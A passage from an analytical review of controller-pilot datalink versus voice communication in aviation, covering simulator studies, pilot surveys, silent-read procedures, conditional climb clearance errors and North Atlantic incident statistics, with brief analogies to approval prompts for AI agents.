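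Datalink can also move conversation from the radio into the cockpit. In an experiment by Harvey and colleagues (2002), also in Johnson's summary, crews using datalink spent less time talking to controllers but more time discussing the messages with each other, and their total communication time went up.

Smith, Lee and colleagues (2004) compared voice and datalink for requests from pilots. Datalink requests made the pilots' intentions clearer, but controllers noticed spoken requests more readily, especially when they were busy. According to Cardosi and Lennertz, controllers approved 68% of the requests the first time. When they refused one, they called the crew by voice.

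These results are compatible with Kerns's if the two channels are used for different purposes. Voice is good for getting attention and working out a compromise, and text is good for giving the exact wording of the result. Problems arise when both channels carry separate instructions at nearly the same moment. Johnson and colleagues suggest that pilots could make a request by voice, get a spoken acknowledgment, and then receive the clearance by datalink. They did not test this, though their participants had already begun to mix the channels on their own.

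### Overhearing other crews

Pilots call the shared radio frequency a "party line". A crew that hears the pilots ahead ask to fly around a storm can start planning its own detour, but it won't hear a request sent by datalink.

Fan cites work by Midkiff and Hansman (1992) and by Pritchett and Hansman (1995) that identified important information pilots pick up by listening to the shared radio channel and might lose with datalink. *Increasing use of Controller Pilot Data Link Communication (CPDLC)*, a list of possible hazards compiled by the Dutch aerospace research center NLR, notes that a cockpit display of nearby traffic does not fully replace the radio. The display shows where other aircraft are, but pilots can also hear on the radio what those aircraft are about to do.

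We know that the information crews overhear from other crews is important, but not how much worse they fly without it. Comparing voice with datalink can't isolate that effect, because the form of the crew's own clearances also changes. A cleaner experiment would send every crew its clearances in the same way and vary only whether it could hear the other crews. The loss of overheard information has no more bearing than radio congestion does on the choice between chat and structured prompts for AI agents.

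### Time spent looking down

Reading a message takes a pilot's eyes off the instruments and the window. *Design and Evaluation of a Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) Interface* (Fugedy, Letsu-Dake and colleagues, 2009) tested a Honeywell design with four pilots on a simulated flight from Albuquerque to Phoenix. The pilots spent about 45% of the flight on datalink tasks (range 30% to 76%) and missed 14% of the required altitude callouts. They caught and corrected all their other errors.

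The four pilots gave mostly low to medium workload ratings, but all of them said afterward that they had lost some awareness of the flight. People who feel comfortably busy may not notice what they are missing, so a low workload rating is weak evidence that a communication channel is safe.

The 45% is a rough figure because Fugedy and colleagues added up the time spent handling messages and did not track the pilots' eyes. They also had no voice group, so the study does not show how many callouts the same pilots would have missed while listening to the radio. They blamed the screen's position on the center console, outside the pilot's main field of view, more than the menus or page layout.

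Other experiments changed only the interface. Fugedy and colleagues cite one by Lancaster (2008) in which datalink messages took more time and effort when shown as text than when read aloud by a synthetic or recorded voice. Fan compared four simplified screen arrangements and found little difference on simple tasks. Harder tasks took longer on a single screen and were fastest on two screens with separate functions. Some of the extra time and effort that datalink appears to require therefore comes from particular cockpit hardware.

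### What simulators can and cannot measure

Simulators are good at measuring response times, workload and accuracy, because researchers can repeat a situation and change one thing. They are much worse at measuring rare errors. Suppose pilots get 0.8% of voice clearances wrong, which was the readback error rate on the en route tapes, and datalink halves that rate. An experiment would need about 5,800 clearances on each channel to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the pace of Mueller and Lozito's study, more than 100 crews would have to fly for a day on each channel. Detecting a similar reduction in errors that controllers also miss, which occurred about once in 1,200 clearances on those tapes, would require an experiment roughly ten times larger.

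Researchers get around this by planting errors, but then crews meet far more errors than they would in real life. Mueller and Lozito asked their crews to object to anything impractical and then put something objectionable in three out of four messages, so those crews had every reason to read carefully. An airline pilot may see hundreds of acceptable clearances in a row, and a day-long simulator session can't show how this affects the pilot's attention over several years or at the end of a long night flight.

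Cardosi and Lennertz advise treating simulator results as a "best case", because in most of these studies the software worked perfectly, the procedures were clear and nothing unexpected happened. Johnson's simulation was an exception, since a bug kept the storm still on the pilots' screens while it moved on the controllers'. The advice seems right for accuracy and response times, but the simulations may have understated datalink's appeal to pilots. The participants had used voice for their whole careers and had only brief training on the datalink procedures, so some of their dislike might have faded with practice.

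## Pilot surveys and cockpit reading procedures

Unlike many participants in the simulator experiments, pilots who use datalink at work have had time to get used to it and to make mistakes with it. In *An Assessment of Flight Crew Experiences with FANS-1* (2001), Smith, Brown and colleagues surveyed 318 Boeing 747-400 pilots from three airlines who had used datalink on South Pacific routes. Cardosi and Lennertz, who summarize the results, consider them the best guide to what makes datalink clearances hard for pilots.

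| What pilots reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The presentation of clearances was not always adequate | 91 of 295 (31%) |
| Had overlooked part of a clearance with several elements | 62 of 305 (20%) |
| Had misunderstood a conditional clearance | 64 of 304 (21%) |
| Had misunderstood latitude and longitude coordinates | 12 of 128 (9%) |
| Had been unsure whether a message answered their request | 52% |
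| Had switched to voice to resolve a question about a clearance | 62% |
| Had rejected a clearance because its intent was unclear | 36% |
| Wanted to know that a controller had seen their message | 74% |

The denominators vary partly because not every pilot had received every kind of message. Cardosi and Lennertz give only percentages for the last four rows.

Most of these figures count pilots who had a problem at least once, so they are not error rates. Suppose 20% of pilots had ever overlooked part of a clearance with several elements. If each pilot had received 20 such clearances, the error rate would be about one in 90 (1.1%), a little worse than the 0.8% readback error rate on the en route voice tapes. If each had received 200, it would be about one in 900 (0.1%), which is far better than the voice rate. The survey also leaves out errors that pilots never noticed or had forgotten. Nearly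 every airline pilot has probably misheard a spoken clearance at least once, so a similar survey about voice might look worse.

For *A Survey of Flight Crew Experience with FANS-1 ATC Datalink*, Smith, Moses and colleagues (1998) divided datalink work into seven routine tasks, such as logging on and answering controllers, then asked about the steps where the equipment might support pilots poorly. Choosing questions this way is good for finding design faults, but the answers are little help in judging how well datalink works overall.

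Self-reports are much better evidence of confusion, because a log of messages can't show that a pilot was unsure what one of them meant.

### Matching answers to requests

Half the pilots had been unsure whether a message answered their request, which is surprising because datalink numbers each message and tags each reply. In one case, a pilot asked to go 10 nautical miles left of the route because of weather, and the controller replied in free text with a clearance to go 10 miles right. Standard messages also confused some pilots, because the cockpit screen could show the word REQUEST with the controller's answer, as if the controller were requesting something. Tagging a reply evidently doesn't help much unless the screen also makes clear which request it answers.

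Pilots also had trouble interpreting silence. A third said responses to urgent requests, such as those to avoid weather, took unacceptably long, and 20% said the same of routine requests. One wrote that crews "Frequently must use emergency authority to deviate". These complaints came from oceanic flights more than 20 years ago, but silence can also be ambiguous over land. In the US domestic system as Cardosi and Lennertz described it before its launch, an unanswered request passes from one controller to the next within a center but not between centers, so a crew that changes centers has to ask again.

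L3Harris' *Pilot Handbook US Domestic En Route CPDLC* (2024) says that a timer starts when a message goes out to an aircraft, and the system notifies the controller if no reply arrives in time. Crews get longer to answer messages that load a route, because they have to check the route. InterPilot (2017), the magazine of the pilots' federation IFALPA, reported that controllers at Maastricht could not let messages time out because this could ruin their plans. This account comes from one control center, not a survey, but it helps explain why a delay that seems minor to a crew can matter to a controller.

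AeroSafety World (2009) published a later survey in which 48 US pilots said how they would rather reply to air traffic control. Of these, 34 preferred speaking, 12 preferred typing and two had no preference. We can't infer much from this about fixed replies, because pressing a WILCO button takes far less effort than typing.

### Pages and reply buttons

The 91 pilots who said clearances were not always presented adequately complained most often about messages that took up two or more pages. Others mentioned free text or non-standard wording, the layout, and conditional clearances. A cockpit screen may have room for only a few lines, so the same clearance can fit on one page in one aircraft and need two in another. ALPA shows a departure clearance split across two pages on an Airbus-style display.

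Some cockpits hold back the reply buttons until the pilot has displayed every page of a clearance. This should prevent a pilot from accepting a clearance without opening its second page, which seems worthwhile, but a pilot in a hurry can still page through to the end without reading.

A pilot can read a page and still miss an instruction because of its layout. One crew reported that its screen showed UNABLE REQUESTED ALTITUDE DUE TO TRAFFIC in large letters, followed in small letters by a clearance to climb to FL350. The crew missed the clearance and stayed at FL340.

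Several airlines have crews print messages so that they don't miss a second page. Missing one caused an altitude violation over the ocean, according to Mueller and Lozito. But printers can put pages in the wrong order or fail to print the last one, so Cardosi and Lennertz insist that crews must review every message on the approved cockpit display before acting on it.

Button labels can also confuse pilots. In cockpits where one ACCEPT button stands for WILCO, ROGER and AFFIRM, a pilot uses it to commit to a climb, acknowledge information or answer yes to a question. REJECT can send UNABLE or NEGATIVE. If a controller asks whether an aircraft could accept FL350, the pilot may mistake the question for a clearance. A button marked AFFIRM might alert the pilot to the mistake, but ACCEPT would make sense as a reply to either. An approval prompt for an AI agent could have the same weakness if its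 "Accept" button sometimes lets a command run and sometimes just dismisses a notice.

Pilots can't always learn one display and rely on it. Cardosi and Lennertz cite a finding by Chandra and colleagues (2020) that how a clearance is displayed depends on the hardware and software version, and can differ between aircraft of the same type at one airline. In Professional Pilot, a Boeing 737 captain called datalink a great improvement over voice but complained that it typically works differently in each type of aircraft.

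Of the 90 surveyed pilots who had received loadable messages, 32 found it at least moderately difficult to predict which part of a message the LOAD prompt would load.

### Reading before speaking

Two pilots who hear a clearance on the radio can each form their own understanding before they compare. With datalink, one pilot often sees the message first. If that pilot reads it aloud, the other may then expect the text to match what they just heard and miss any difference.

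ICAO recommends a procedure pilots call the "silent read". Each pilot reads the message alone, either at the same time or one after the other, before they discuss whether and how to act on it. The first reader can say "we got a reroute" but should not say what the new route is. ICAO also wants both pilots to review the crew's own messages individually before sending them.

A 2019 report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's confidential program for pilots and others in aviation, describes a crew that misread a departure clearance containing the words "EXCEPT TURN LEFT HDG 360". The pilot who opened the message read EXCEPT aloud as EXPECT. The captain then read the message too, but agreed with the version they had just heard.

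Over land, crews may not have time for a silent read of every message. Cardosi and Lennertz consider a silent read less important for a simple change of radio frequency, but they want both pilots to assess any clearance that changes the aircraft's path before acting on it.

Despite ICAO's recommendation, only one of the seven carriers whose practices Lennertz and Cardosi (2015) reviewed told crews to read messages silently. Two told the pilot who was not flying to read the message aloud and the other pilot to verify it. The other four specified no procedure. This was a small review of written procedures, and it does not show what crews did or what airlines teach now. Airlines still have their own procedures, and the Data Communications Implementation Team described its January 2026 guidance as a supplement to them.

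Reading datalink messages aloud is an understandable habit, because it works well with voice clearances. Cardosi and Lennertz describe a procedure in which one pilot reads back an altitude while entering it in the autopilot panel, and the other points to the number to confirm it. Airlines credited this with a significant reduction in altitude errors. But in that procedure both pilots have already heard the controller, so each can check the number against their own memory. A pilot who hears a colleague read a datalink message aloud has only the colleague's version until they look at the screen.

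A silent read won't help much when both pilots make the same mistake for the same reason. Their reasons are often related, which makes it more likely that both will miss the same detail. If the reasons were unrelated and each pilot missed a detail once in 100 messages, both would miss it only once in 10,000. In another 2019 report, both pilots separately reviewed a departure clearance on the cockpit screen and neither saw its 4,000-foot altitude restriction. In a third crew, both pilots read the message independently but missed part of a new route because the screen showed it several lines away from the rest. In such cases, a better layout would probably help more than a third reader.

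### Tests of the silent read

Baker, DiMare and Boehm-Davis (2013), in *Data Communications Human Factors*, compared three reading procedures with 36 pilots, working in pairs on a desktop flight simulator. Each pair flew three flights of about 25 minutes, one with each procedure. In the first procedure, the pilot who was not flying read each message aloud and the flying pilot did not read it. In the second, the flying pilot read the message silently after it was read aloud. In the third, both pilots read it silently, one after the other.

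| Procedure | Average time to reply | Pilots who preferred it | Pilots who thought it most error-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot reads aloud | 19.8 seconds | 14% | 39% |
| One reads aloud, then the other reads silently | 22.4 seconds | 83% | 0% |
| Both read silently | 23.8 seconds | 3% | 61% |

Reply times did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Pilots had a significantly lower workload when only one of them read the message, judging by how quickly they said they were ready for a question from the experimenters.

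In a second experiment, six more crews flew first with no set procedure and then with silent reading. Without a procedure, one pilot almost always read the message aloud. The average reply time rose from 19 to 32 seconds with silent reading, a significant difference. Pilots answered questions about their flight faster with silent reading, which suggests better awareness of the situation. But silent reading always came second, so practice could explain the faster answers. Practice is a less likely explanation for the slower replies, since it should have made them faster.

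Neither experiment shows which procedure prevents more errors. In the first, Baker and colleagues observed only eight misreadings across all three procedures, and they could detect a mistake only when someone spoke. They learned of two misreadings during silent reading because one pilot revealed them in the discussion afterward. The pilots' opinions don't settle the question either, since most thought silent reading was the most error-prone procedure, while ICAO recommends it to prevent errors.

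Some of the pilots' behavior supports ICAO's concern about reading messages aloud. On six occasions the flying pilot apparently did not read the message at all, each time after the other pilot had read it aloud. In several other cases, the flying pilot began carrying out the clearance before reading it. Hearing a message may therefore bias the second reading or lead people to skip it.

Having a second pilot also helped crews avoid missing part of a message. In the first experiment, the flying pilot had to remind the other pilot nine times to open a message's second page, including five times during silent reading. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions alone has nobody to remind them to read the rest of a request.

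Baker and colleagues recommend that both pilots read the message silently, then one read it aloud and the other confirm it, though they did not test this combination. The procedure seems sensible because it keeps the two readings independent and then exposes any disagreement, much as a spoken readback does between a pilot and a controller.

Mueller and Lozito's simulator studies don't settle the question. Crews in the earlier study, who read messages aloud from the screen, were faster than crews in the later study, who printed the messages and read them silently. Printing accounts for some of the difference in speed. The crews who printed rated the messages easier to understand, at 4.0 out of 5 against 3.4, but the two studies used different sets of messages. Mueller and Lozito did not compare accuracy between the procedures.

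A better experiment would put an actor in one seat and have them misstate the same altitudes to every crew. The actor would speak before the other pilot read the message in half the crews, and afterward in the rest. If ICAO is right, pilots who read first should catch more errors. Researchers could test approval prompts in almost the same way. An AI agent would describe its command incorrectly, and users would see the description either before or after the command.

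## Message logs and altitude deviations

About a fifth of the pilots in the South Pacific survey had misunderstood a conditional clearance at least once, but the survey did not include how many of these clearances they had received. Datalink computers can supply that number because they record every message. Researchers have compared those records with reports of aircraft that left their cleared altitude, so we know more about how often crews misread conditional clearances than about any other datalink error.

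### Clearances to climb later

An airliner crossing an ocean gets lighter as it burns fuel and can then fly more efficiently at a higher level, so crews often ask to climb. If another aircraft is in the way but will soon be clear, the controller can immediately send a clearance that takes effect later.

Cardosi and Lennertz describe a crew that asked for FL360 and were refused because of traffic. More than an hour later, at 22:54, the controller sent one message with four elements.

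| Text of the clearance | What the crew had to do |
|---|---|
| MAINTAIN FL350 | Stay at the present level for now |
| AT 2320 CLIMB TO AND MAINTAIN FL360 | Start climbing at 23:20 |
| CLIMB TO REACH FL360 BY 2330 | Be at the new level by 23:30 |
| REPORT LEVEL FL360 | Tell the controller on arrival |

The crew replied WILCO a minute later and reported level at FL360 at 22:57, 23 minutes before the climb should have begun. An immediate climb satisfies the third line, so that line would not alert a crew that had missed the second. In four other early climbs that Cardosi and Lennertz list with exact times, the aircraft were at the new level 11 to 20 minutes before they should have left the old one.

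Early climbs are dangerous because controllers set the start time to keep the aircraft away from other traffic. In one case, a second aircraft was still using the higher level, and the two lost their required separation. In another, a controller wrote that the outcome could have been much worse if the aircraft had been two or three minutes closer together. That controller routinely added a few minutes to the start time as a buffer.

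Crews who made this mistake usually say they did not see the start time. In a 1999 report, both pilots had read the message but "only saw the 'CLIMB TO AND MAINTAIN FL350'". Some crews also mentioned fatigue.

### Forty-three to one

*A Study on the Use of Conditional Clearances* (Kraft, 2014) examined large height deviations, which are departures of 300 feet or more from the cleared flight level, over the North Atlantic from 2007 to 2012. In New York's oceanic airspace, 55% of the deviations attributed to pilots involved a conditional clearance. Messages that combined a start time with a deadline, like the one above, alone accounted for 33%, and the usual mistake was to climb too early.

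In *The Effects of Conditional Clearances on Altitude Deviations*, Lennertz, Cardosi and Yost (2019) repeated the analysis with newer data. They used logs of nearly 4 million datalink messages from exchanges that controllers started at the New York, Oakland and Anchorage oceanic centers between 2014 and 2017. Pilots' voluntary reports would have been a poor substitute for these logs. The researchers found 210 reports to NASA's confidential program, filed over six years, in which an airliner strayed from its assigned altitude in cruise, but none mentioned a conditional clearance.

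In 2017, the three centers sent 82,582 "reach by" messages, which contain CLIMB TO REACH (level) BY (time), and only 1,918 "at time" messages, which contain AT (time) CLIMB TO (level), a ratio of about 43 to 1. A crew that receives a "reach by" message on its own can start climbing immediately, and usually does. Lennertz and colleagues think crews get used to this and then respond the same way to a combined message, because it ends with the "reach by" instruction.

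How often the familiar ending follows a start time matters more to a crew than the 43-to-1 ratio between controllers' use of the two elements. In the 2014–2017 logs, about 1 in 28 "reach by" messages from New York included a start time, compared with 1 in 320 from Anchorage and 1 in 1,050 from Oakland. Crews flying mainly over the Pacific could go for years without seeing such a message. The pilot in the loss of separation described above said it was their first "at time" climb clearance in six years of oceanic datalink flying.

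Most of these crews had asked for the higher level and were waiting for it, so hope as well as habit may have led them to misread the clearance. But two cases suggest that habit matters even without that hope. In 2017, a crew asked to climb, but the controller told it to descend at a set time and reach the new level by a later one. The crew descended early. In the other case, a controller gave a combined clearance to a radio operator to pass on by voice. The operator, who had no reason to want the aircraft higher, left out the start time and relayed only the "reach by" part, and the aircraft climbed four minutes before the controller expected.

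Fixed wording probably contributes to this error because it makes a rare clearance look almost exactly like a common one. Approval prompts for AI agents could have the same problem if an unusual condition comes before a request that the user has approved many times.

Using the combined message less often should reduce the total number of early climbs, but crews may be more likely to misread each one that remains. New York's "at time" messages fell from 2,150 in 2015 to 1,319 in 2017 while its "reach by" messages increased, so the ratio of "reach by" to "at time" messages rose from about 20 to 1 to 38 to 1.

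### Deviations per message

Counting deviations without counting messages can be misleading. Suppose "reach by" and "at time" messages had each led to ten deviations in 2017. The two would look equally risky in a list of incidents, but about 1 in 8,260 "reach by" messages would have led to a deviation, compared with about 1 in 190 "at time" messages.

We can get closer to real rates for New York. Lennertz and colleagues examined altitude deviations reported there from January 2014 to June 2018 and attributed 35 to pilots. Of these, 23 involved a conditional clearance. Dividing the number of messages by the deviations that followed climb clearances gives these rough figures:

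| Climb clearance from New York | Messages, 2014–2017 | Deviations, January 2014 to June 2018 | Rough rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reach by" alone | 172,133 | 4 (all late) | 1 in 43,000 |
| "At time" alone | 655 | 3 (all early) | 1 in 220 |
| Both in one message | 6,289 | 12 (all early) | 1 in 520 |

Messages with a start time were far more likely to end in an altitude deviation than messages without one. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a crew can climb too early only when the clearance tells it to wait.

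The table does not support the usual view that a start time combined with a "reach by" deadline is worse than a start time alone. Cardosi and Lennertz describe the "at time" restriction as less of a problem by itself, and Kraft found more deviations with the combination. But New York put a "reach by" deadline in nine out of ten of its "at time" messages, so we would expect most of the deviations to involve both even if the deadline made no difference. The deviation rate per message looks higher for the start time alone, though with only three cases this could easily be chance. Perhaps any familiar instruction to climb can distract a crew from the time that precedes it. The 1999 crew missed the time in a message that, as they described it, had no "reach by" part.

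None of these are true error rates. The deviations cover six more months than the messages, which makes every rate in the table look slightly too high. On the other hand, crews that started a minute or two early may have gone unreported. The reports are also short summaries, and some may not give the full text of the clearance.

Lennertz and colleagues give their own estimate, the best published, of one large height deviation per 600 combined messages, based on 2017 data. They don't show the calculation. New York sent roughly 1,200 combined messages that year, so two deviations would produce that figure. They found one in North Atlantic monitoring data and one in FAA data, and they warn that the two sets of reports probably overlap. If both reports describe the same flight, the rate would be closer to 1 in 1,200.

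### Putting MAINTAIN first

In 2010, Portugal proposed that controllers begin every clearance for a later climb or descent with MAINTAIN and the current level, so that a crew that reads only the first line would stay at that level. ICAO put this advice in its datalink manual, but it was not required in US airspace. New York's controllers left MAINTAIN out of 288 of their 6,289 combined messages, or 4.6%.

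One of the pilots from the 1999 incident had suggested the same wording and was sure it "would have solved the prob". But in 2008, another crew received a clearance that began MAINTAIN FL340 and still climbed straight to FL370. They were level at FL370 seven minutes before they were cleared to start climbing, and the controller did not query it until seven minutes after that start time.

MAINTAIN was apparently present in 11 of New York's 15 early climbs, so it doesn't always prevent the error, though it may make it less common. The other four apparently lacked MAINTAIN, and between one and four of those followed a combined message. If all four did, crews climbed early after about 1 in 70 combined messages without MAINTAIN and 1 in 750 with it. If only one did, the rates would be about 1 in 290 and 1 in 550. Leaving MAINTAIN out might multiply the risk by between about two and ten. It might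 also have no effect, if the people who wrote the reports sometimes omitted MAINTAIN when they summarized a clearance.

For newer equipment, ICAO has also changed AT to AT TIME and BY to BEFORE TIME. The second change addresses a different mistake, in which crews read BY as the time to start. One crew, told to be level at FL370 by 22:17, was only passing FL352 at that time. The FAA wrote in a safety alert on oceanic errors that most crew errors centered on conditional clearances and that pilots misapplied both AT and BY. Nobody seems to have published error rates for the new wording.

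Other fixes rely less on careful reading. When Lennertz and colleagues wrote their report, some aircraft could remind the crew when it was time to act, but none had a system to stop them from acting too soon. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2021) describes an alert for this error. After the crew accepts a conditional clearance, the flight management system monitors the altitude selected on the autopilot panel. If the selected altitude moves more than 150 feet from the current one before the condition is met, the message CLEARANCE COND NOT MET appears.

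This check is well designed because pilots normally select the new altitude before the aircraft starts to climb. It compares the crew's action with the clearance data, so it works even if both pilots have misread the text. But it only warns the crew, and it does not cover conditional heading clearances.

Controllers have a similar tool on the ground. *Safety Net on the NAT*, an article by OPSGROUP, a membership group for people in flight operations, describes software that shows controllers when a crew has selected a level other than the one cleared. The article reports that North Atlantic performance improved a lot in the second half of 2019, after controllers got this and other monitoring tools. Other things could have changed in those six months, so the timing at most suggests that the tools helped.

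The most thorough solution would be for the ground computer to hold the clearance until the crew can act on it, so that they never see a condition they could overlook. Lennertz and colleagues say this is technically possible but that nobody has explored it because of the expected cost and complexity. Holding an action until its condition is met should be much easier for an AI agent. If a user approves an action on the condition that a backup finishes first, the agent's software can often check that the backup has finished instead of relying on the agent or the user to remember the condition.

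### Comparing datalink with voice

Early climbs are a well-documented problem, but they don't show whether datalink is safer than voice overall. Lennertz and colleagues also analyzed the 107 large height deviations reported over the North Atlantic in 2017. The monitoring group attributed 46 of them to pilots. Of these, 26 involved datalink and 10 involved voice, while the medium was not identified in the reports of the other 10.

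Of the 36 altitude deviations with a known medium, 72% involved datalink. That doesn't show which medium had the higher rate of deviations, because nobody has published how many clearances controllers sent by voice. Datalink had the lower rate only if it carried more than 72% of clearances. Its rate would be less than a third of the voice rate if it carried 90% of clearances, and 2.6 times the voice rate if it carried 50%. The medium is unknown for ten more deviations, so the true threshold could be anywhere between 57% and 78%.

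Even a count of clearances would be the wrong denominator for some deviations, because in 20 of the 46 the crew climbed without any clearance. Six of those crews went to a level they had requested but not been given. Misread replies and questions led to some of these climbs. Only nine of the 46 deviations involved a conditional clearance, and one involved the combination of "at time" and "reach by". The error that researchers have measured best was therefore a small part of the North Atlantic total that year, but a large part of New York's.

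The same gap affects a more specific claim. According to Lennertz and colleagues, Kraft found that crews were particularly likely to climb early when a conditional clearance came by datalink. In the newer New York data, 14 of the 15 early climbs followed a datalink message, and the medium of the other is unknown. If crews were equally likely to climb early after a voice clearance, and controllers sent 90% of conditional clearances by datalink, there would be a 23% chance that all 14 known cases involved datalink. If controllers sent 70% that way, the chance would be less than 1%.

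There are still good reasons to believe the claim. Lennertz and colleagues point out that a controller can stress the start time in speech but not in text. A readback would also often reveal that a pilot had missed the start time, but a WILCO would not.

It may be possible to find the missing count. Radio operators' records of the oceanic messages they relay could show how many clearances went out by voice. Comparing voice with datalink would still need care, because aircraft without datalink may be older or have less experienced crews, and controllers may choose voice when something is already going wrong.

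### Recent North Atlantic safety reports

ICAO's yearly figures have a denominator, but it is flight hours, not clearances. The figures come from ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2024 and 2025; NAT stands for North Atlantic). The last column gives an estimate of fatal midair collisions caused by aircraft being at the wrong height. ICAO's target is no more than 5 per billion flight hours.

| Year | Large height deviations per 100,000 flight hours | Estimated vertical collision risk per billion flight hours |
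|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 5.1 | 8.8 |
| 2023 | 4.5 | 20.3 |
| 2024 | 7.1 | 33.1 |
| 2025 | 6.2 | 22.0 |

This airspace had no accidents in any of these years, but the risk estimate has been well above the target since 2023, and deviations became more frequent in 2024. ICAO links the 2024 figures to interference with satellite navigation, bad weather, poor coordination between control units and confusion over new procedures. It also says people may have become better at detecting and reporting events.

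The two columns don't always rise and fall together because the collision estimate depends heavily on how long aircraft stay at the wrong level. In 2025, two long events accounted for 44% of the estimated risk. The four longest deviations in 2024 lasted 22, 24, 28 and 71 minutes. A climb that puts an aircraft at its new level 23 minutes too soon could be among the worst events of the year if the controller did not step in.

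Neither report divides height deviations between voice and datalink, so we can't use the trend to judge which is safer. The reports do show that misunderstood datalink messages are still a problem. In 2024, crews who misread, misunderstood or wrongly acted on a datalink message contributed to 32 of the 478 events that ICAO's reviewers examined, or 7%. These events included navigation errors as well as height deviations. In 2025, the most common crew error in events that carried a collision risk was acting incorrectly on a datalink message or, more often, not acting on it at all. ICAO found that coordination failures between control units were a more common cause than any crew error.

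### Gander's switch to datalink and back

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Gander, the Canadian center that handles the western side of the North Atlantic. Crews used to need a separate oceanic clearance before crossing. Gander abolished this requirement in December 2024, and crews now fly the route and level in their flight plan unless a controller changes them. At the same time, Gander began sending those changes by datalink instead of voice.

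According to OPSGROUP's *NAT CPDLC Route Uplinks Crew Confusion and Errors*, one aim of sending route changes by datalink was to reduce readback and hearback errors. But the way the new routes arrived and loaded into the flight management system confused crews. In May 2025, Canada's air navigation company temporarily went back to giving route changes by voice before aircraft entered oceanic airspace.

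Reported events across the North Atlantic rose from 478 in 2024 to 661 in 2025, and ICAO attributes most of the increase to the end of oceanic clearances. Gander accounted for most of the increase in the first months of 2025, and its reports returned to normal in the second half. The increase began with datalink and ended after the return to voice, which is stronger evidence of a connection than a rise alone would be.

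It is still hard to say how much of the trouble came from datalink, because crews had to learn a new procedure at the same time and may just have got used to it by the summer. Most of the problems also seem to have involved routes, not altitudes. But Gander shows that moving a message from speech to text can add errors at first, even when the change is meant to remove them.

In 2025, 39% of all reported events involved a mix-up between the flight plan and the clearance, and controllers prevented a route deviation in 90% of those. One useful check was the datalink message CONFIRM ASSIGNED ROUTE, to which the aircraft replies with the route it is set to fly. Datalink contributed to some of these mistakes but also helped controllers catch them. A count of reported events doesn't separate the two effects, because it includes mistakes that controllers caught in time.

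## Incident reports of misread and misloaded clearances

Unlike counts of deviations, incident reports can often explain why a crew flew to the wrong level or along the wrong route, because pilots and controllers describe what they saw and what they thought it meant. For their 2022 review, Cardosi and Lennertz searched more than 4,000 mandatory reports from controllers and 85 voluntary reports from pilots to NASA's confidential program.

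The review contains fewer than 4,000 datalink errors because many of the mandatory reports concern voice. The search of oceanic airspace produced 370 reports, of which 38 described a pilot deviating from a clearance. Only seven of those involved a change the pilot had requested by datalink.

Cardosi and Lennertz divide the crew's work into reading a clearance, interpreting it and entering it into the flight management system. The crew must also carry out the clearance and answer it, which can go wrong too. Conditional clearances caused the most misreadings in the mandatory reports. The other main errors are these:

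| Where it went wrong | Error | Does it also happen by voice? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Seeing the altitude the crew had requested | Yes |
| Reading | Missing a small change in a revised clearance | Yes |
| Reading | Overlooking one of several messages that arrived close together | Yes, when spoken instructions follow each other quickly |
| Interpreting | Taking a question for permission | Yes |
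| Interpreting | Taking "expect" for a clearance | Yes |
| Interpreting | Taking a partial reroute for a direct route | Less likely, because the controller reads out the new points |
| Entering | Mistyping a route | Yes |
| Entering | Losing the departure procedure when loading a new route | No, because it comes from the LOAD prompt |
| Acting | Agreeing to a clearance and not carrying it out | Yes |

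### Reading what one expects

Crews who have asked for an altitude tend to see that altitude in the reply, even when the controller has assigned a different one. In one report, a crew at FL320 asked for FL340, and the controller cleared them to FL330. The crew replied WILCO and climbed through FL337, into conflict with another aircraft at FL340. A readback might not have exposed the mistake, since another crew, who had asked for FL330 by voice over the ocean, correctly read back a clearance to FL300 and then reported level at FL330.

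Pilots can misread even a refusal as an approval. A crew at FL380 asked for FL390 because of the weather, and the controller's reply began UNABLE HIGHER ALTITUDE DUE TO TRAFFIC. Three minutes later the aircraft was at FL384 and too close to other traffic. Cardosi and Lennertz find nothing in the wording to explain the error and attribute it to the pilots' hope of being cleared to climb.

ICAO advises controllers who can't grant a requested altitude to reply UNABLE before offering a different one. This should make pilots less likely to mistake the offer for approval of their request, but it can also lead them to miss the offer, like the crew that overlooked a clearance in small letters below an UNABLE. ICAO used to recommend sending the alternative in a separate message but now also accepts putting both in one.

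Revised routes are easy to misread when they are nearly the same as the old ones. In 2015, a crew crossing the Atlantic found that the flight computer still held two points at 50 degrees north when the clearance put them at 51. The pilots, who had just reread their airline's procedures for oceanic route clearances, corrected the points in time to stay on the cleared route. Pilots also say they occasionally receive a "revised" clearance identical to the one they already have, which gives them a reason to expect no change the next time.

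A person approving an AI agent's commands would have the same difficulty with a command that differed from the previous one by a single character. Software could help by marking the difference.

Crews can also overlook a whole message when several arrive together. One of the four incident reports in the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *CPDLC Domestic Operational Issues* (2023) describes a crew that received three messages in under two minutes while descending toward Chicago Midway. The crew accepted a descent to FL210. It then entered an instruction to cross a point called MEGGZ at 11,000 feet in the computer, but mistakenly thought it had also accepted the message. It did not see a separate message clearing it direct to MEGGZ. The controller noticed that two replies were missing and asked about them by voice.

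The equipment made this mistake more likely. The pilots had to turn to a second page to accept the crossing instruction. The chime for a controller's message also sounded like the one for messages from the airline, and landing data arrived during the exchange.

Putting everything in one message to avoid this can cause other problems. Another crew missed the cancellation of an earlier altitude clearance because the controller had included the cancellation in a reroute, and a pilot suggested sending the two separately. In a simulator study by Morrow and Rodvold (1993), summarized by Cardosi and Lennertz, pilots made fewer readback errors with two short spoken messages than with one long one, but did worse when the second message came within five seconds of the first. Separate messages probably help only if the crew has time to finish with one before the next arrives.

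### Questions and forecasts taken for permission

One crew answered the message WHEN CAN YOU ACCEPT FL360, which only asks about timing, and climbed. The pilot later explained that he had taken it for an instruction. Another crew, asked about FL390, replied that it could "do it now" and left its level without a clearance.

The mistake is understandable, because people often phrase requests as questions ("Can you close the window?"). Mueller and Lozito noted that pilots may also assume a controller would ask about a level only if it were available. Pilots make the same mistake by voice. When a controller asked one pilot whether the aircraft was "able 3-6-0 for traffic", the pilot answered "3-6-0 works" and began to climb.

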